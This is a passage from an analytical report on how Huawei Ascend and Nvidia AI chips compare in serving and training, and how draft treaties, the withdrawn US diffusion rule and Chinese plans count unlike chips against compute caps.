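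InferenceX results also require caution. Cunningham notes that the benchmark's conditions favored Nvidia compared with how DeepSeek actually uses its chips, with several advantages that included shorter prompts and software written specifically for Nvidia hardware. His figure of 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day for a DeepSeek fleet that mostly serves V4 Flash comes from a model he adjusted to match measured systems.

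### What a smaller operator gets

DeepSeek employs some of the best performance engineers in China and worked closely with Huawei. Yu (2026), a university researcher, describes in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* using a single machine of 16 Ascend 910 chips, a generation older than the 950, for two jobs. In one, V4 Flash graded the answers of twenty other language models, with tens of thousands of prompts for each. In the other, a version of the model that can read images took two standard tests.

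Both jobs ran correctly, but Yu first had to make twelve changes to the source code of the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular serving program. One bug corrupted the model's internal results without causing a crash. Under sustained load, chip-level faults repeatedly crashed the service, so Yu added a monitor that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

Yu also had to switch off features that make serving faster. In the image job, Yu disabled an operator that merges calculation with communication because it failed during startup. Huawei's trace for V4 Flash relies on operators of this kind. The safest setup for the grading job left out multi-token prediction, which raised decode throughput by 6 to 49 percent in Huawei's 2025 test.

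Throughput on the grading job peaked at about four simultaneous request streams. With six or more, requests piled up, more of them failed, and total output fell. Yu attributes this to the operator library and the scheduler, not to the chip's arithmetic speed.

Yu acknowledges the study's limits. It covers one machine and one line of software, the two jobs were chosen to test the least mature features, and later releases have probably fixed some of the faults. It also did not run the same jobs on Nvidia chips under controlled conditions, so it does not provide a conversion factor.

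A software vendor, by contrast, reported no errors when running the same model. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*, a product documentation page, describes a test on 16 Ascend 910B3 chips, also split into two groups of eight. Alauda sent 480 requests at each of three levels, with 8, 16 and 32 requests at a time. Alauda sells the platform it tested, and its test was much smaller than Yu's, which used tens of thousands of prompts. But the result suggests that some of Yu's trouble came from the software version and settings, which a well-supported operator could change.

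The gap between operators makes it hard to count chips fairly against a cap. If regulators derived a conversion factor from DeepSeek's results, they would credit every Ascend with output that many state centres could not achieve. If they based it on Yu's experience, DeepSeek could run far more serving capacity than its allowance suggests.

### How quickly a conversion factor goes stale

The largest reported gain in the Ascend's serving speed is on the 950DT, where TecnoAndroid reports that decode throughput rose from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second per card, a factor of 2.75. Time per token fell slightly, from 5.0 to 4.7 milliseconds, so each user's speed rose from 200 to about 212 tokens per second. Dividing throughput by each user's speed gives about 12 simultaneous users per card before the change and about 32 after it.

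These numbers are much less reliable than the production ratios. TecnoAndroid does not name a source for them or give a date or prompt length for the earlier figure. Software explains only part of the increase. DeepSeek improved its code for attention and for communication between chips, and Huawei updated its programming tools, but DeepSeek also spread the model's experts over 64 cards instead of 32.

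With more cards, each one holds fewer experts and can decode for more users per pass, but the cards have to exchange more data. The 950DT has fast enough links for this. *Huawei outlines roadmap for Ascend AI chips* (RCR Wireless, 2025) gives their speed as 2 terabytes per second, 2.5 times that of the 910C. An owner whose chips sit in separate small servers could not get the full improvement from a download. Such hardware was scarce earlier in the year, when DeepSeek warned that V4's throughput would suffer until Huawei shipped its large 950PR machines at scale (Chow and Chen, *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*).

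TecnoAndroid puts the new speed at about 30 percent of a GB200's at equal responsiveness, lower than the 42 percent in the production data. The two shares may apply at different delays, because users in the production data received 138 tokens per second, not 212. The 6,800 also cannot be compared with the 1,943 tokens per second that Zuo and colleagues measured on the 910C, because the models, prompts and delays all differ.

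If both of TecnoAndroid's figures are right, the update would greatly change a conversion factor between the chips. An updated Ascend's 30 percent share of a GB200's decoding speed implies that a GB200 decodes about 22,700 tokens per second. One GB200 would have equalled about 9.2 Ascends before the update and 3.3 after it. If an agreement had fixed the first ratio, a centre with an allowance worth 1,000 GB200s could have installed 9,200 Ascends, which after the update would decode as fast as more than 2,700 GB200s.

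Nvidia's chips also improve with software, and the evidence for this is better because SemiAnalysis publishes its benchmark code. Shan and colleagues measured V4 Pro, the larger V4 model, on B200s from its release in late April until 5 June. At 50 tokens per second for each user, output rose by a factor of about 1.7, from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt. On the B300, one set of software changes tripled throughput in less than a week. If Blackwell gains as much as the Ascend over the same period, the ratio between them stays the same, so regulators would have to retest both chips.

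The first measurement of a chip's serving speed can be misleading. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports that throughput on AMD's MI355X rose from 20.4 to 2,256 tokens per second in 26 days, while each user's speed rose from 2.4 to 9.4 tokens per second. The first version barely worked, so the 110-fold gain in throughput reflects the low starting point more than the chip itself. Part of the gain came from switching the experts' weights from FP8 to FP4. Chinese chips with immature software could improve similarly after each new model's release, in which case a test in the first week would greatly understate their performance.

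Better software can improve older imported chips too. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes work on serving the 1.6-trillion-parameter model on Nvidia's H20, which is still widely used although it has no FP4 circuits. Because the H20's memory is fast relative to its compute rating, an hour of engineering on its software could add more serving capacity per unit of allowance than an hour spent on a faster chip.

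Regular retesting would reward poor results if a user's allowance depended on a measured factor, because a chip that tested poorly would use up less of the cap. A user could submit its chips with last year's software and install the new version after the test.

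## What the chips deliver in large training runs, and how often they fail

An operator who serves a model can add chips a group at a time, because each group answers its own users. A large training run spreads a single calculation over thousands of chips, which wastes more of their rated speed. The work done is the chips' combined rated speed multiplied by the run's utilization, the share of time it is productive and the time elapsed. If the state centre trained in FP8 on its 19,800 Ascend 950DTs, each rated at 1,000 teraFLOPS, it would need about 32 days to perform 10²⁵ operations at 30 percent utilization and 60 percent productive time. If both shares were half as large, it would need about 130 days. Evidence on these two shares is thin, and for Chinese chips it comes almost entirely from the companies that made or used them.

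### Why one chip can hold up thousands

The chips exchange results after every step, so none can start the next until the slowest has finished. If one chip in 10,000 takes 1.2 seconds for a step that takes the others one second, the whole cluster takes 1.2 seconds and loses a sixth of its capacity. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for large clusters, treats such slow parts as a harder problem than crashes because they are more difficult to detect and can delay thousands of steps.

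A broken part can halt the whole run. The paper cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 chips in which a link between a network card and a switch lasts five years on average. With one such link per chip, a link would fail roughly every 26 minutes.

Hardware failures disrupt serving less than training because operators run many copies of a model and can send requests to the copies that still work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which software moved work from failed serving machines to healthy ones, but a failure among the training chips meant restarting the whole job. A bug in Nvidia's communication library also hid broken network cards, so training hung until a monitoring program stopped it.

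One fault can still stop a copy of a model that runs across hundreds of chips, though the other copies keep serving requests while the failed one recovers. *ReviveMoE* (2026) proposes a faster way to recover from such faults.

### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei has published utilization figures for two models it trained on Ascend chips, Pangu Ultra and Pangu Ultra MoE. Cunningham attributes the 30 percent figure to Pangu Ultra, but it belongs to Pangu Ultra MoE.

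| | Pangu Ultra | Pangu Ultra MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 135 billion | 718 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | all | a small fraction |
| Ascend chips | 8,192 | about 6,000 |
| Utilization before final tuning | about 43% | 18.9%, on about 4,000 chips |
| Utilization after tuning | over 52% | 30.0% |

The first model, which Huawei's Pangu team describes in *Pangu Ultra* (2025), is dense, meaning that every weight takes part in processing every token. The workload is therefore predictable. A major source of waste was the division of the model's layers among groups of chips, which work like stations on an assembly line. The last stations have nothing to do when a batch starts, and the first have nothing to do when it ends. With p stations and n small batches in a row:

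idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

Huawei used eight stations and reports an idle share of 30.45 percent, which fits n = 16, since 7 ÷ 23 is about 30.4 percent. Its engineers then gave each chip six thin slices of the model instead of one thick slice, which has the same effect as multiplying n by six, and the idle share fell to 7 ÷ 103, or 6.8 percent. Other software changes, including merging some calculations with communication, then raised utilization from about 43 to over 52 percent.

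The second model is a mixture of experts, like DeepSeek-R1, so its chips exchange more data, and chips holding popular experts stay busy while others wait. According to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by the same team, the engineers overlapped much of this traffic with calculation, moved some intermediate results out of the chips' memory, and shifted experts between chips as demand changed. Output rose 2.4-fold, from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second, which is consistent with the reported 1.5-fold increase in chips and 1.6-fold increase in utilization.

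For other users, 30 percent is probably a good result for this kind of model. Huawei simulated about 10,000 designs on the Ascend 910B and chose the one with the best throughput. Even so, its simulator predicted 15.5 seconds for a training pass that took 17.2. A state centre without Huawei's engineers, or a firm whose model was not designed for Ascends, might stay closer to Huawei's starting point of 18.9 percent.

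### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

A much larger run followed in 2026. Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, said it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model from scratch on 50,000 domestic chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports more than 50,000 chips and over 35 trillion tokens of training data.

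Meituan has not named the chip. Cunningham infers an Ascend 910B or something comparable, because Meituan said its chips had less memory than the 80 gigabytes of Nvidia's H800. The Ascend 910C has more than the H800, at 128 gigabytes. But according to xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, people in the AI community infer a 910C, partly from clues that point to 64 gigabytes per die.

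The memory figure fits either the 910B or the 910C. If Meituan counted each of the 910C's two dies as a processor, as Huawei's software does, its 50,000 chips would be 25,000 910Cs with 64 gigabytes per die. Its cluster also consists of superpods with up to 48 machines, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses the 910C, has 48 servers. The 910C is therefore at least as plausible as the 910B.

An inspector would need to know what Meituan was counting. Fifty thousand of the fastest 910Bs amount to 20,000 H100-equivalents, and 25,000 910Cs amount to about 19,000, but 50,000 complete 910Cs would amount to 38,000.

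### How long the LongCat run probably took

Cunningham estimates the length of the run from the amount of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each weight in use. Two produce the model's prediction, and about four more work out how to change the weight. LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for an average token:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

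If the model used all its parameters for every token, the total would be about 3.4 × 10²⁶. The rule leaves out attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones) and some smaller items, so Cunningham treats the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Converting the total into days requires several more inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | Meituan's statement |
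| Rated speed per chip | about 400 teraFLOPS in FP16 | Implied by Cunningham's result |
| Utilization | 30% | Assumed from Pangu Ultra MoE |
| Productive time | 40–75% | Cunningham's assumption |

Fifty thousand such chips have a combined rated speed of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, of which 30 percent, or 6 × 10¹⁸, would be useful. The run would take 19 days without interruptions, 26 days if 75 percent of the time were productive, and 48 days if 40 percent were. Cunningham's base case is 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days, which corresponds to productive time near the middle of his range.

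The range also depends on the chip's rated speed. The 20-core version of the 910B is rated at only 313 teraFLOPS, and with that chip the range would be 33 to 62 days.

Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a second-hand summary of Meituan's account, says that training took more than a month. This agrees with the estimate but can't confirm its separate inputs, because a 33-day run on these chips implies only that about 17 percent of all rated operations went into the model. That could mean 30 percent utilization with 58 percent productive time, or 22 percent utilization with 80 percent productive time.

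The accounts also disagree about whether Meituan has reported its utilization. xyzlabs puts it above 30 percent, while Cunningham says the company disclosed neither utilization nor the time it lost to failures.

Pangu Ultra needed nearly the same number of operations as LongCat. With 135 billion weights and 13.2 trillion tokens, the same rule gives 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations. At 52 percent utilization, 8,192 chips rated at 400 teraFLOPS would take about 73 days without interruptions, or roughly 600,000 chip-days. LongCat's estimated chip time is nearly three times that, partly because its utilization is lower and partly because Cunningham allows for interruptions.

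If a use cap counted the operations used to train the models, the two runs would use about the same allowance. If it counted rated speed multiplied by hours, LongCat would use about 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations and Pangu Ultra about 2.1 × 10²⁵, plus whatever Pangu Ultra lost to interruptions.

*LongCat-2.0*, Meituan's model card, reports no rollbacks and no unrecoverable loss spikes (sudden jumps in the model's error) during the run. This probably means the engineers never had to discard training because the model had gone wrong, but chips may still have failed. Tabbit's summary describes safeguards that include checks for accidental bit flips, automatic rerouting around broken links, and stress tests before a repaired link returns to service. Outsiders cannot verify any of this, but Cunningham finds the account technically feasible.

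### DeepSeek and continued training

In the best-known report of failure, the Financial Times wrote in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had tried to train the successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips, had run into persistent technical problems and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training. The report gives no utilization or failure rate, so it doesn't show how far the attempt fell short. Huawei had already published its Pangu results, but its engineers had designed those models around the Ascend.

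The role of Ascends in training DeepSeek V4 is unclear. DeepSeek said in April 2026 that it had optimised the model for them, and Reuters later reported that Ascends had done some of the training. But training has two main stages: pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, and post-training, in which developers refine it with methods such as reinforcement learning. Cunningham notes that reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating trial answers. That work resembles serving, where Ascends do relatively well, and it doesn't require one cluster to stay synchronised for weeks.

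Cunningham finds no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on its Huawei chips. The software for Huawei's Ascend chips that DeepSeek released in December doesn't settle the question, because it runs finished models rather than training them. A commentator in Global Times nevertheless called the release an example of "training Chinese models on Chinese chips".

Claims that a developer trained a model entirely on Ascends also need some care. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two Huawei models that read both images and text. Huawei did all of its training on Ascends, but the models' language components started with weights from DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Huawei then trained the larger model on only about 108 billion tokens. By the rule of six operations, this took at most about 2.4 × 10²² operations, a quarter of one percent of LongCat's total.

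Even this smaller job needed new software. Chen and colleagues explain that training programs written for Nvidia chips do not run directly on Ascends. They also found one common operation so slow in Huawei's tools that they rewrote it as a matrix multiplication.

### How often clusters fail

Published failure figures mostly concern Nvidia chips, and they vary widely. *ReviveMoE* cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent per month. If that rate is per chip, a cluster of 50,000 chips would have a failure every 17 to 43 minutes. If it is per eight-chip server, the same cluster would have about four to ten failures a day. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster of 16,000 Nvidia A100s whose failure rate varied by a factor of seven over time.

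Failures take more time from a run when each one is slow to fix. A failure typically strikes halfway between two saved copies of the model, so on average:

productive time ≈ 1 − (restart time + half the saving interval) ÷ time between failures

*SIGMA* (2025) describes how engineers automated fault detection and job restarts on a cluster of about 2,000 newly introduced accelerators. The average recovery time afterward fell from 2.52 hours in the first month reported to 0.16 hours in the last. If the cluster failed every ten hours, productive time would rise from 75 to 98 percent on the same hardware, ignoring any work that had to be repeated.

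Reported productive time ranges from less than half of a training run to nearly all of it. *ReviveMoE* cites a review that found failures took up 56 percent of the training time of OPT-175B, an early large model from Meta. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) claims 99 percent effective uptime on a cluster of thousands of GPUs. Its engineers excluded machines that had failed before because those were more likely to fail again.

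The upper end of Cunningham's 40 to 75 percent range for LongCat looks cautious. A cluster ten times as large as BlueLM's would fail about ten times as often. If each failure took up the same amount of time, productive time would fall from 99 to about 90 percent. But a larger cluster takes longer to restart, and its chips may be less reliable.

A failed chip can also idle healthy ones until someone replaces it. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* simulates an H100 cluster at the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3. In the simulation, more than 0.1 percent of the chips were out of service for 81 percent of a 15-day period. If each layer's calculations are divided among 64 chips, losing one makes the other 63 unusable for that job, so having 0.1 percent of chips out of service removes about 6 percent of capacity. Pangu Ultra's layers were each divided among only eight chips, which would limit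 this loss to under 1 percent. Huawei's large supernodes make wider splits possible, but each failure then idles more chips.

The main public claim about Ascend training clusters is that daily failures fell 70 percent and utilization rose 1.5-fold. Cunningham attributes both changes to Huawei, while xyzlabs attributes them to Meituan's work on LongCat. Neither gives the failure rate before the cut, so the claim is no basis for comparing Ascends with Nvidia chips.

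The effect of a 70 percent cut in failures depends heavily on the missing baseline. If each failure wastes an hour, the cut raises productive time from 50 to 85 percent for a cluster that fails every two hours, but only from 90 to 97 percent for one that fails every ten hours. A single 16-chip Ascend machine that Yu used repeatedly crashed while serving a model. This suggests that reliability can be a real problem for ordinary operators, but the crashes don't show how often a training cluster fails.

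### Three exchange rates and Liang's four to one

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that his 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. Cunningham tested this four-to-one ratio against the GB300, Nvidia's rack-mounted version of the B300, and found three different ratios, depending on the type of work.

| Basis of comparison | Ascends per GB300 |
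|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Serving, by Cunningham's model of the 950DT | 2.9–3.3 |
| Liang's ratio | 4 |
| Rated speed in the same number format | about 5 |
| TPP, for the 950DT | 6.75 |
| Delivered training | 8–10 |

Cunningham gives a single range for rated speed and serving, three to five Ascend chips per Blackwell chip, and considers Liang's figure of four a reasonable planning ratio for serving. The range is wide partly because it is uncertain which chips Liang meant. In FP16, 16,000 Ascend 910Cs would equal 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwell chips, or about three to one. For the 950 series, Cunningham puts the ratio at 4.5 to 5.1, so Liang's figure falls between the two.

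Cunningham's comparison with a benchmark also roughly supports a ratio of about four for serving. In the test, a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens per day, or 1.1 billion per chip. He estimates that 16,000 Ascends could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion per day, or 190 to 300 million each, a ratio of 3.7 to 5.7. At the Ascends' theoretical maximum of 6.9 trillion, the ratio would be about 2.5. The Nvidia figure comes from a test under favourable conditions and the Ascend figure from a model. In DeepSeek's own live traffic, the ratio against an unspecified Blackwell chip was about 2.7.

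The gap is wider in training because Nvidia's chips can do more arithmetic and also use a larger share of that capacity, and the two advantages multiply. Cunningham's example is Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used, so he assumes the same 35 trillion tokens as LongCat and estimates that training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. He estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, and that 50,000 GB300s could in theory finish in about five.

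His figures can be used to separate the effects of rated speed and utilization. If the GB300 runs FP8 at about 4,700 teraFLOPS, its rated speed is 4.7 times that of a 950DT. A five-day run would use about 24 percent of the GB300s' rated operations for training, while a 49-day run would use about 11 percent of the Ascends'. Together, the 4.7-fold difference in rated speed and the roughly twofold difference in utilization account for the nearly tenfold difference in run time.

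The eight-to-ten ratio is much less certain than the memory ratio, which comes from datasheets. Huawei planned to release the 950DT only in late 2026, so the estimate for training on it relies on runs with older chips. The five-day estimate for Nvidia is theoretical and may leave out losses that the Ascend estimate includes. On the other hand, Cunningham's figures for other cluster sizes may overstate Huawei's performance. He estimates that 81,000 Ascends could finish in 30 days and 27,000 in 90, which assumes that a cluster three times as large loses the same share of its time to failures.

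Cunningham estimates that the final training run may use a fifth or less of the computation needed to develop a model, with the rest going to experiments, smaller test versions and post-training. Much of that other work can run on smaller groups of chips, where a failure interrupts less work. A single training ratio would therefore understate how much Ascend chips contribute to the whole development program.

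A cap in H100-equivalents does not account for these delivered ratios. An allowance of 10,000 covers either 19,800 Ascends or 2,930 B300s. If Cunningham is right about training, those Ascends would do the work of only 2,000 to 2,500 B300s, 16 to 32 percent less than the 2,930 B300s. In serving, the same Ascends would do the work of 6,000 to 6,800 B300s.

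## Rules proposed or used for counting unlike chips

Nearly all published rules for converting different AI chips into one unit start from rated speed, not actual performance in training or serving. They differ over which number format to use and whether to count the chips a country has or the work it does with them. The most detailed rules come from draft treaties that no government has adopted. The United States put limits on whole countries in a January 2025 export rule but withdrew them before enforcement began. Chinese planners announce a national total several times a year but publish little about how they calculate it.

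### Two draft treaties with the same definitions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants governments to halt work toward AI far more capable than people. In November 2025 four of its researchers published a proposed agreement to do this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its counting rules match those in Article II of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both texts restrict training and put large groups of chips under monitoring, but neither gives a country a total compute allowance.

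In both texts, a group of chips with a combined TPP above 16 H100-equivalents is a "covered chip cluster", which the MIRI agreement allows only in monitored facilities. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or have links between servers that carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. A single Ascend 910C in a CloudMatrix has an outside link 16 times that fast, so a state centre could not avoid monitoring by declaring each server a separate machine.

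The next table shows the largest group of each chip that stays within the limit and how long that group would take to perform 10²² operations, the size above which a training run needs approval under the MIRI agreement. The calculation assumes that every chip achieves 50 percent utilization and trains in FP8 if its hardware supports that format.

| Chip | Largest unmonitored group | Combined rated speed | Days to 10²² operations |
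|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 31.7 petaFLOPS (FP8) | 7.3 |
| Ascend 950DT, 36 cores | 28 | 29.0 petaFLOPS (FP8) | 8.0 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4 | ≈19 petaFLOPS (FP8) | 12 |
| Ascend 910C | 21 | ≈16 petaFLOPS (FP16) | 15 |

The limit treats these groups as roughly equal, but one trains twice as fast as another. The B300 group is relatively slow because the chip's FP4 speed sets its TPP and because a fifth chip would exceed the limit. The 910C group is relatively slow because the chip has no FP8 circuits. The error is tolerable for MIRI's purpose, since the agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and even the fastest of these groups would need two years to reach that total. A national allowance would leave no such margin, because its users would normally use all of it.

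MIRI's researchers chose operations per second because they think a chip's speed matters most and its memory matters less. Cunningham's estimates support this for training, where the TPP ratio between the Ascend and the GB300 is closer to his estimated ratio than the memory ratio is. For serving, the memory ratio is closer. Operations per second is therefore a suitable measure for an agreement that restricts training but allows existing models to keep running, and would suit a general cap on computing less well.

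### How the drafts count an FP8 operation

Both texts also limit or monitor training by total operations, and here they use a different rule. A run's size is either its FP16-equivalent operations or the operations it performed in the format it used, "whichever is higher". The texts do not define the equivalent. If it follows bit length, as TPP does, the rule works like this for each operation:

| Format used | Operations performed | FP16 equivalent | Count toward the limit |
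|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| FP16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FP8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| FP4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

A chip running in FP8 therefore gets no discount. Suppose a state centre trains on 1,000 of the fastest Ascend 950DTs at 30 percent utilization. It would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 70 days using FP16, or about 37 days using FP8. The limit allows the same amount of training either way, so FP8 lets the centre finish sooner but not train a larger model. If the rule weighted operations by bit length alone, the centre could train in FP8 for about 75 days and perform 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

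This rule seems the right choice for a limit on models. A training run of a given size needs about the same number of multiplications in either format, and if FP8 is precise enough, the resulting models should be about equally capable. The rule also removes the incentive to use ever shorter formats to save allowance.

Two details could still cause disputes. In a run that mixes formats, an inspector could apply "whichever is higher" to the total or to each operation. If 90 percent of operations were in FP8 and 10 percent in FP32, applying it to the total would give the actual number of operations, while applying it to each operation would give 10 percent more. The texts also refer to operations "done", which could include steps repeated after a failure. In that case, an owner of unreliable chips would reach the limit with a smaller model.

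The rule counts operations regardless of which chip performs them, so it needs no conversion factor between Ascend and Nvidia chips. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which Cunningham estimates used roughly 10²⁵ operations, would be about ten times the limit for new training. Huawei's MindVL, which started from existing weights and used at most 2.4 × 10²² operations, would need approval but fall below the separate limit of 10²³ for further training of older models.

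Under the MIRI agreement, a technical body proposes changes to the definitions, and in an emergency it can alter the training limits and the cluster size for thirty days. Beyond that, it needs the consent of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, each with a veto. Either government could therefore block a correction if a new Ascend chip made the old ratings unfair.

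### The withdrawn American limits on countries

The US rule of January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, came closest to giving countries allowances. It divided countries into three groups. Close allies were largely exempt, while China received no allowance because it was in the group already under arms embargoes and chip controls. Most other countries were in the middle group. As the law firm Steptoe (2025) explains, each of these could order up to 50,000 H100-equivalents until 2027 before its buyers needed a special authorization. That is about 792 million TPP.

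The limit covered new American-controlled chips, but not chips that a country already had or made itself. It converted unlike chips to a common measure, so a country could use its full allowance on either 50,000 H100s or about 21,000 B200s. A country that signed an agreement with Washington could double its allowance.

The rule's exemption for small orders could undermine its national limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents. Each buyer in a middle-group country could order up to 1,700 H100-equivalents without a licence, and these did not count toward the limit, so thirty such buyers could together order more than 50,000. Steptoe notes that Chinese firms had already created subsidiaries to get around licensing limits, and that former officials suggested cutting the exemption to about 500.

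Another provision barred the largest American cloud companies from putting more than 7 percent of their total AI computing power in any one middle-group country. Checking that percentage still requires a common unit, because each company has to add up every kind of chip it runs worldwide.

The Trump administration revoked the framework in May 2025, about a week before enforcement was due to begin, and promised simpler guidance. Critics had called the rule too complicated and warned that it would push undecided countries toward Chinese suppliers. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that guidance of 31 May 2026 instead restricted sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The November 2026 rule on rented chips still sets its threshold in TPP, the unit used for the framework's limits.

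### What a Chinese exaflop contains

China's planners set computing targets in exaFLOPS and sometimes specify the number format. On 26 November 2026, two agencies in the southern province of Guangdong issued a computing plan with targets in FP16, according to 第一财经's *广东：到2028年智算规模突破1000 EFlops（FP16），全省数据中心绿电使用占比超80%* (2026). National reports are less specific. For example, Xinhua's account of the industry ministry's five-year plan gives a 2030 target of 9,800 exaFLOPS without a format.

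| Figure | ExaFLOPS | Format stated | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong, 2028 target | over 1,000 | FP16 | AI computing |
| Guangdong, 2030 target | over 2,500, aiming for 4,000 | FP16 | AI computing |
| Shenzhen, 2030 target | over 150 | none | "real-time available" computing |
| China, September 2026 | 2,592 | none | AI computing |
| China, November 2026 | 3,100 | none | all computing |
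| China, 2030 target | 9,800 | none | AI computing |

Guangdong's plan suggests that the national target, whose number format is missing, is in FP16. Guangdong's expected share of the national target would be 26 to 41 percent in FP16 but 51 to 82 percent in FP8, which is hard to believe for one province. The comparison with fleet estimates also pointed to FP16, though Guangdong may have set its target without regard to the ministry's. The Shenzhen figure, reported by the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, is only 6 percent of the provincial minimum, although Shenzhen is one of the province's two largest cities. This is probably because "real-time available" computing means something narrower than installed chips.

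Older Chinese totals mixed far more kinds of hardware. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, estimated the country's total computing power at 135 exaFLOPS in its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*. For general-purpose computing, it counted only servers, not personal computers or phones. A glossary from the Beijing city government likewise combines processors and GPUs in one FLOPS figure, and equates one exaFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers or 500,000 server processors. Tianhe-2A peaks at about 100 petaFLOPS in 64-bit numbers, so five of them make only half an exaFLOPS in that format. The comparison works if the glossary counts 32-bit operations, but it does not specify a format. A reader comparing 135 with 3,100 could not tell how much of the growth came from a change of format.

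Adding up chips' FP16 ratings is itself a conversion rule. Under it, the fastest Ascend 950DT counts as 0.55 of an H100, the same as by TPP. The two measures give different results for the B300. If it runs FP16 at about the B200's speed, it equals 4.3 of those Ascends in FP16 and 6.2 by TPP.

Because Guangdong states its target in FP16, the target can be roughly converted into a number of chips. Reaching 1,000 exaFLOPS would take about a million H100s or 1.8 million of the fastest 950DTs, which is more than all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Yet the plan encourages computing centres to choose domestic chips first and acknowledges a generational gap in single-chip performance, according to extracts in Securities Times.

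### Chinese standards for measuring chips

Several Chinese standards deal with unlike chips, but the official announcements do not mention a factor for converting a count of one maker's chips into an equivalent count of another's. The closest to one is a national guidance document on efficiency indicators and test methods for AI computing clusters, which the market regulator approved in November 2026. 第一财经 reports that it is the first in China to set unified tests for both training and serving. A test method could supply the data for a conversion factor, but someone would still have to choose the reference chip and the mix of tasks.

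Other documents concern making unlike chips work together. A government action plan, 算力互联互通行动计划, calls for connecting public computing resources across different chip designs, with standards and identifiers by 2026 and basic national coverage by 2028. An industry standard of December 2025, T/CESA 1463—2025, concerns pooling different chips in one system. Pooling software needs data on which chip suits which job, but it can schedule jobs without a figure for how many Ascends equal one H100.

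Chinese authorities are still laying the groundwork. In May 2026 the market regulator and the NDRC released a guideline on metrology (the science of measurement) for AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026). In September the industry ministry's chief engineer said officials would speed up work on a guide to computing standards, Xinhua reported.

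China's own totals might become less reliable under a cap, because provinces would gain by leaving chips out. A province with a target of 1,000 exaFLOPS instead gains by counting generously, perhaps including idle machines or undelivered chips. An inspector could compare totals from before and after the cap, and would want to settle the counting method before the incentive changed.

### Rated operations

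Rated speed is the easiest unit to agree on in advance, because it stays the same when an owner installs better software. An inspector needs to know how many chips there are and exactly which version each one is, including the number of active cores for a 950DT. A timed matrix multiplication can then confirm the rating.

Owners could exploit the rating by buying chips that are strong in something it leaves out, such as the H20, which has high memory bandwidth. A cap could borrow the "whichever is higher" idea from the MIRI agreement and compare each chip's TPP and memory bandwidth with an H100's, then count the chip by the larger ratio.

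| Chip | By TPP | By memory bandwidth | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, 32 cores | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Ascend 950DT, 36 cores | 0.55 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Nvidia B300 | 3.41 | 2.39 | 3.41 |

One B300 would then count as 2.9 of the 950DTs, close to the ratio in DeepSeek's live traffic. But a state centre that trained on those Ascends would use more than twice as much allowance for the same arithmetic, even though they perform worst in training, so the gap there would widen.

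A maker could also sell chips with some cores switched off and let the owner turn them on after the inspection. There is no public evidence that Huawei's slower 950DTs allow this. Regulators could guard against it by counting every 950DT at the 36-core rating unless the maker proved that the cores were permanently disabled. Without that proof, a 28-core chip would count for 29 percent more than its real rating.

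### Delivered performance by workload

A cap is meant to limit what people can do with computing power, and a test on real tasks measures that more directly. The United Nations telecommunications agency similarly argues, in a recommendation on benchmarks for AI clusters, that as systems become more varied, users want one metric based on real applications (ITU, 2022).

An inspector would need much more access to measure a chip's performance than to check its rating. The chip would have to run a reference model with agreed software, prompts and latency limits. The inspector would also have to know how the owner divides its fleet between training and serving, because one conversion factor cannot describe both.

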